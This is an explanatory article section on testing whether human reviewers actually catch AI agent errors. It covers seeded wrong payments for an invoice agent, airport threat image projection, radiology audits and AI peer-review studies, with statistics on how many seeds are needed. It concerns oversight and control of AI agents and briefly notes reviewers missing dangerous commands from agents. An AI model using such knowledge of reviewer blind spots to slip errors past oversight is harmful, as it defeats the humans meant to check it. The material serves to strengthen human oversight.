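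## How can the human part of a workflow be stress-tested?

A company can test a reviewer much as it tests software, by creating the failure the reviewer should catch and seeing what happens. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that a company has to specify and validate along with the rest of the workflow. Under VITAL, the company rates the risk of a use of an agent before counting any benefit from having a reviewer.

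*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that tests under the EU's AI Act will fall between a checklist and an experiment. A checklist could confirm that the invoice company has a reviewer, a stop button and a training course. Finding out whether these stop wrong payments requires an experiment, run by people who know how to do user studies.

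The test starts with a statement of what the person is there to prevent. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a useful statement is "the clerk stops payments to accounts that don't belong to the supplier, before the bank settles them." "A clerk approves every payment" is useless, because a clerk could satisfy it without reading anything. The company should then set a pass mark before it runs the test, because almost any result can look good enough afterwards. Next it creates the failure, measures the outcome, changes whatever let the failure through and runs the test again.

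### Eight tests for the invoice agent

| Failure | How to create it | What to measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reviewer | The clerk on duty secretly agrees to ignore one request | Who decides, and when | Someone with authority decides by 3:30 p.m., or the payment stays on hold |
| Surge of requests | Send reviewers 100 copies of old requests within ten minutes | Requests that miss their deadline, and what the software does with them | Every urgent request gets an answer in time, and silence releases no money |
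| Seeded wrong payment | Mix 100 altered copies of old payments into the queue over a month | Detection rate and false rejections | Reviewers catch at least 69 and hold no more than 5% of correct payments |
| Missing evidence | Remove the delivery note or the supplier's previous account number from 20 copied payments | How often the reviewer asks for it or holds the payment | 18 of 20 |
| Mistaken approval | A manager deliberately approves a wrong payment in a rehearsal | Time until someone else notices | Someone cancels it before 4 p.m. |
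| Mistaken override | A clerk tries to release a duplicate invoice that the agent has correctly blocked | Whether the preview or a second clerk stops it | One person's decision releases no money |
| Wrong redirection | The tester tells the agent to pay last month's invoices instead of this month's, and the operator has to confirm the agent's restated plan | Whether the operator spots the mistake | The operator corrects the plan before any payment goes out |
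| Stop during a batch | From a random point in a practice batch, every payment has the wrong account number | Payments that leave the outgoing queue before the halt, and any that go out overnight | None |

These pass marks are only illustrations, but a company can work out its own from what it is willing to lose. If the invoice company can accept $8,000 a day in wrong payments, it can let two of the five through, so its reviewers have to catch 60%. (The pass mark is 69 out of 100 to allow for luck.)

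### Running the tests without harm

A failed test must not be able to move money. The last four tests in the table should run in a copy of the system whose payment tool isn't connected to the bank. But seeded payments have to go into the real queue, since clerks may try harder when they know they are practising. The payment tool can keep a hidden list of the seeds and block them even if the reviewer approves them. Before adding the first seed, the company should test this block with a one-cent payment to its own account.

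Researchers did something similar at a Boston hospital with real patients' scans (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were tests. The researchers gave each inserted case an invented name and record number and kept it out of official reports. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. None reported recognising an inserted case before then, and the researchers suggest that hospitals could use the method as a routine audit.

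In the payments example, somebody would also have to remove the seeds from the day's totals and make sure no supplier receives a notice about one. A manager outside the review team should hold the list of seeds and be able to call off a test if a real emergency begins. Creating a surge of 100 requests on the last working day of the month would be unwise.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

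Many airports routinely use seeded errors. In threat image projection, the X-ray software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. A security screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it added one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the false image; otherwise, staff search the bag. The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 in relation to radar monitors and industrial inspection.

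The largest body of evidence comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Software added the threats to images of 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, and the researchers compared the two sets of results.

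Screeners who caught more false images also caught more real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the false images. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who catches 90% of the images to catch 90% of real threats. Seeded errors therefore seem better for comparing people, or tracking them over time, than for estimating how many real errors get through.

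One possible reason for the gap is that some of the fake images look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners examined scans based on 600 images from a working airport. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the laptop and belt beside it. Poorly aligned threats were slightly easier to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that fixing them all would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so seeds evidently don't have to be perfect to be useful.

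At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years until many screeners were close to the maximum, which made it hard to tell which were better. They may have improved at the job, or they may have come to recognise the images, of which the airport had to replace only a tenth each year. The data fit both explanations. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images once the average approaches 90%.

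The researchers also couldn't count false alarms in the airport's data, because screeners stop bags for harmless reasons too, such as an oversized bottle of water. A screener with a high score might be good at spotting threats or might just stop a lot of bags. The invoice company can avoid this problem by checking each held payment with the supplier and counting how many were correct.

### Seeded errors in AI review

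Most seeding in AI review so far has been in experiments. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, for example, used one seed per person. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to correct the errors adequately, according to epocrates, a medical information service.

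In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, consultant Leigh Coney suggests that banks periodically put errors into AI outputs, track whether reviewers find them, and share the results anonymously with the team. The article also cites a survey of 230 US bank professionals in which 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety, making it the most common answer.

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" in *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI. A reviewer who disagrees with the AI is given deliberately misleading information, presumably to see whether they stand by a sound objection. For instance, after a clerk holds a seeded payment because the account number is new, a message could claim that the supplier has confirmed the account by email. A clerk who then releases the payment without phoning the supplier has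 noticed the error but failed to stop it.

Good seeded errors are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a first set of 100 errors, ten in each psychology paper, that AI models reviewing the papers found so easily that the test was useless. Deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the study calculated its main measure, produced better errors. The missing-evidence test also requires a reviewer to notice something that isn't there.

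*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) made four versions of each paper. One was clean, to measure false alarms, and the other three had only four errors each, because real papers seldom contain many. The errors covered general problems, mathematics, numbers and citations, and each type appeared once each in subtle, clear and blatant form. The invoice company could similarly plant wrong amounts, wrong accounts, duplicates and breaches of contract, each at three levels of difficulty. With 100 planted errors, each of the 12 combinations of type and difficulty would have about eight. That would be enough to show whether clerks catch wrong amounts but miss breaches of contract, though not to measure any one combination precisely.

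The same paper notes that its seeded errors may not match the mix that occurs naturally. Errors that have already got past a reviewer are one source of realistic seeds. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record which AI outputs a person reviewed and how, which defects came to light later, how serious they were and how long they took to surface. If the invoice company kept such a record and found that most of the defects discovered late were duplicate invoices, a test full of wrong account numbers would be checking for the wrong kind of error.

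### When the test changes the reviewer

People catch more errors when errors are common, so adding seeded errors can raise the detection rate. In the Boston study, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work but 12% of the same cancers in a test session where half the cases had cancer. To avoid this effect during normal work, the researchers added cases so slowly that cancers made up only about 1% of the scans, compared with the usual 0.3%.

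Five seeds a day would raise the share of wrong payments in the invoice company's queue from 1% to about 2%. If reviewers adjusted fully to the change, the signal detection formula implies they would catch about 63% of wrong payments instead of 50%, and hold about 4% of correct ones instead of 2%. One seed a day for the whole team would raise detection only to about 54%, but collecting 100 results would take nearly five months.

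The 63% would be accurate for as long as the seeding continued, because reviewers who can't tell seeds from real errors would catch more of both. Airports use false images partly for this reason. Permanent seeding could save the company money, since the extra 13 points would save about $2,600 a day and the extra held payments would cost about $230. Reviewers probably adjust less than the formula implies, but a much smaller gain would still be worthwhile. If the company seeded for a month, reported a detection rate of 63% and then stopped, the figure would be misleading, because reviewers would probably drift back towards 50%.

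Reviewers also learn to recognise seeds. A clerk may notice that seeds arrive at ten in the morning, always involve round sums, or come from suppliers the company no longer uses. Testers can check for this by showing someone from another department a mixture of seeds and real past errors and asking which are which. If that person does much better than chance, the seeds are too easy to recognise and need revising. A clerk who expects tests may also mistake a real fraud for one and reject the payment without telling anybody. Clerks should therefore treat every suspicious payment as real until the software identifies it as a test. Airport screeners face the opposite danger, because they may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it added no false image.

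Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors for people who oversee AI agents, and suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge people's performance. Airports have used screeners' scores on detecting false images in this way. The EU prescribes extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2018), based on two years of observation at an Italian airport, found that a change in the airport's use of false images had unplanned effects that could increase workers' resistance.

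Once a score affects someone's pay, it also stops measuring what it used to, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A clerk can raise their detection rate by holding twice as many payments, and colleagues can warn each other when a planted error arrives. The company can limit both problems by telling clerks that it plants errors, publishing results only for the whole team, always reporting false rejections next to detections, and keeping the scores out of pay decisions.

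### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose the reviewers catch all 30 errors in a test. Their true miss rate could still be about 10%, because reviewers who miss one error in ten would catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time (0.9^30 is 0.04). A common way to set an upper limit is to find the miss rate m at which a perfect score on n seeds would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, or roughly m = 3 / n

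If reviewers catch all 30 seeded errors, the upper limit on their miss rate is 10%. To show that they miss less than 1% of errors, the company would need about 300 seeded errors with no misses.

The pass mark of 69 out of 100 comes from the same reasoning. A team that catches 60% of errors on average would score 69 or more only about 4% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the team does better than 60%. However, a team that catches 69% on average would fail almost half the time.

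Small improvements are even harder to confirm. If a new screen raises detection from 50% to 60%, the company needs nearly 400 seeds before the change and nearly 400 after to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically reliable difference. At five a day, that takes about eight months. Confirming a jump from 50% to 75% would take only about 60 seeds before and 60 after.

It takes longest to judge individuals. Researchers call a test's reliability the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them, with the rest due to luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

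k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted the airport data well. On average, screeners had to see 125 false images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough indication. They had to see 214 for 0.8, which the researchers recommend when a score has consequences for someone, and 481 for 0.9. At one seed per clerk per working day, collecting that many results would take about six months, ten months and two years respectively. If clerks vary as much as screeners, reliability after 20 seeds would be only about 0.27, so nearly three-quarters of the variation in their scores would be luck. Two clerks who each catch half of all errors would differ by at least four catches out of 20 about a quarter of the time.

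### When two reviewers miss the same errors

If two reviewers each miss 30% of wrong payments and their misses are independent, 9% will get past both (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). But suppose 20% of wrong payments come from forgeries that neither reviewer could detect on the screen, and each reviewer independently misses an eighth of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but about 21% now get past both. Adding a third reviewer with the same screen could never bring that below 20%.

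To learn whether two reviewers tend to miss the same seeds, the company has to give both the same set separately and count how many both miss. With 100 seeds, it should expect about nine shared misses if the reviewers are independent, and 21 would be good reason to look for a common blind spot. The same count works for a person and an automated check. Anthropic's testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the software missed, so they would have added little as a backup.

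### Putting the results together

The results of separate tests can be combined to estimate how many wrong payments reach a bank. If N payments are wrong, a reviewer is present for a share a of them and catches a share d of those, the number that get through is

N · [a · (1 − d) + (1 − a) · s]

where s is 1 if silence means "pay" and 0 if it means "hold". The company has five wrong payments a day. If a reviewer is present 90% of the time and catches half, 2.75 get through when silence means "pay" and 2.25 when it means "hold".

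Holding looks better than it is because the held payments haven't been reviewed yet. When the reviewer comes back and catches half of the wrong ones, the final figure is 2.5. Compared with paying, holding prevents an average of $1,000 in losses a day but delays about 50 payments, nearly all of them correct. If each delay costs $20 in phone calls and apologies, the delays cost almost $1,000 a day and reviewing the payments costs another $150, so on these figures holding costs slightly more than it saves.

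But the formula assumes that wrong payments are no more common when the reviewer is away, and fraudsters could easily make that false. If 40% of the wrong payments arrived while nobody was there and unanswered payments were approved by default, 3.5 wrong payments a day would get through, and holding unanswered payments would easily be worthwhile.

The formula also helps the company decide what to fix first. If silence still means "pay", a deputy who covers 90% of the reviewer's absences would cut wrong payments from 2.75 to about 2.5, while a screen that raised detection from 50% to 60% would cut them to 2.3. If the two cost about the same, the company should improve the screen.

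Failures often occur together, though, and testing them one at a time will miss that. During a surge, the reviewer answers late and probably also reads less carefully. Seeding a few errors among the 100 requests in the surge test would check for both.

### Why ordinary records are weak evidence

Companies already have records of how many requests reviewers approve, how long each review takes and who clicked what. Using these records takes less work than running tests, but they provide little evidence of whether anyone would catch an error.

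The invoice company's reviewers catch 2.5 wrong payments a day and wrongly hold about ten correct ones, so they approve 97.5% of payments. A clerk who held 12 or 13 payments a day at random would have the same approval rate but catch a wrong payment only about once every eight days. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users as a sign that many approve by reflex, but careful users of a well-behaved agent could have the same rate.

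A very short review time can prove that a reviewer didn't read something, as the 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna suggests, but a long one proves much less, since the reviewer may have been doing something else. Measures of activity can also mislead. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded programmers' typing and cursor movements, and found that neither typing speed nor cursor travel distinguished those who fixed a silent fault from those who didn't. Those who fixed it spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for the others, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Software that scored reviewers by their clicks would have counted this time as idle. Eye movements and heart rate weren't reliable guides either.

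Asking people how thoroughly they had checked helped a little in telling whether they had caught the fault, but asking how confident they were didn't. On a scale of one to five, they rated their checking 4.1 on average when they caught the fault and 3.5 when they missed it. The ratings were useful mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, and they would probably stop being useful if a manager used them to judge people.

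An audit log doesn't show whether the person who clicked "approve" had checked anything. Fully rechecking released payments gives better evidence, but it is slow. Only about one in 200 is wrong, so an auditor who spent ten hours rechecking 200 payments would find one error on average.

Review records can still help show when to test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Either pattern could mean that reviewers are paying less attention, or that the agent has improved and they have noticed. Planting a batch of errors and checking whether reviewers catch them would show which explanation is right.

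### After a failed test

The right change depends on where the failure occurred. If a request went unanswered because the deputy had no login, the company needs to give the deputy one, and training the reviewer would not help. If a clerk held a payment planted as a test and a colleague released it an hour later, the problem is in the override rules.

A missed seed is harder to explain, because the clerk may have been unable to recognise the error or may not have been looking for it. The Boston study suggests a way to tell which. Of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in their normal work, seven were found by all six radiologists in a later test session, so those seven were clearly visible to experts who expected to see some cancers. The company could likewise put its missed seeds into a practice session where half the payments are wrong. If clerks still miss them, the problem is probably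 the screen or their knowledge of the contracts. If they catch them, more training in what a wrong payment looks like is unlikely to help, and the company should look at workload, the consequences for the clerk of a false rejection, or how few errors reach the queue. The comparison isn't perfect, since a practice session differs from normal work in other ways.

Reviewers should also find out what they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they started the next three, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for some of the rise, because the study had no group without feedback.

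The retest needs fresh seeds, because clerks will remember the old ones. The company should also repeat it whenever it changes the agent, the screen or the team. If clerks keep failing, the company may have to stop relying on them to catch that error. Software can compare all 500 account numbers a day with the last one used to pay each supplier, and block the payment if they differ. A clerk then has to phone the supplier. The company can test this step too, by seeding a changed account number and checking whether anyone makes the call.
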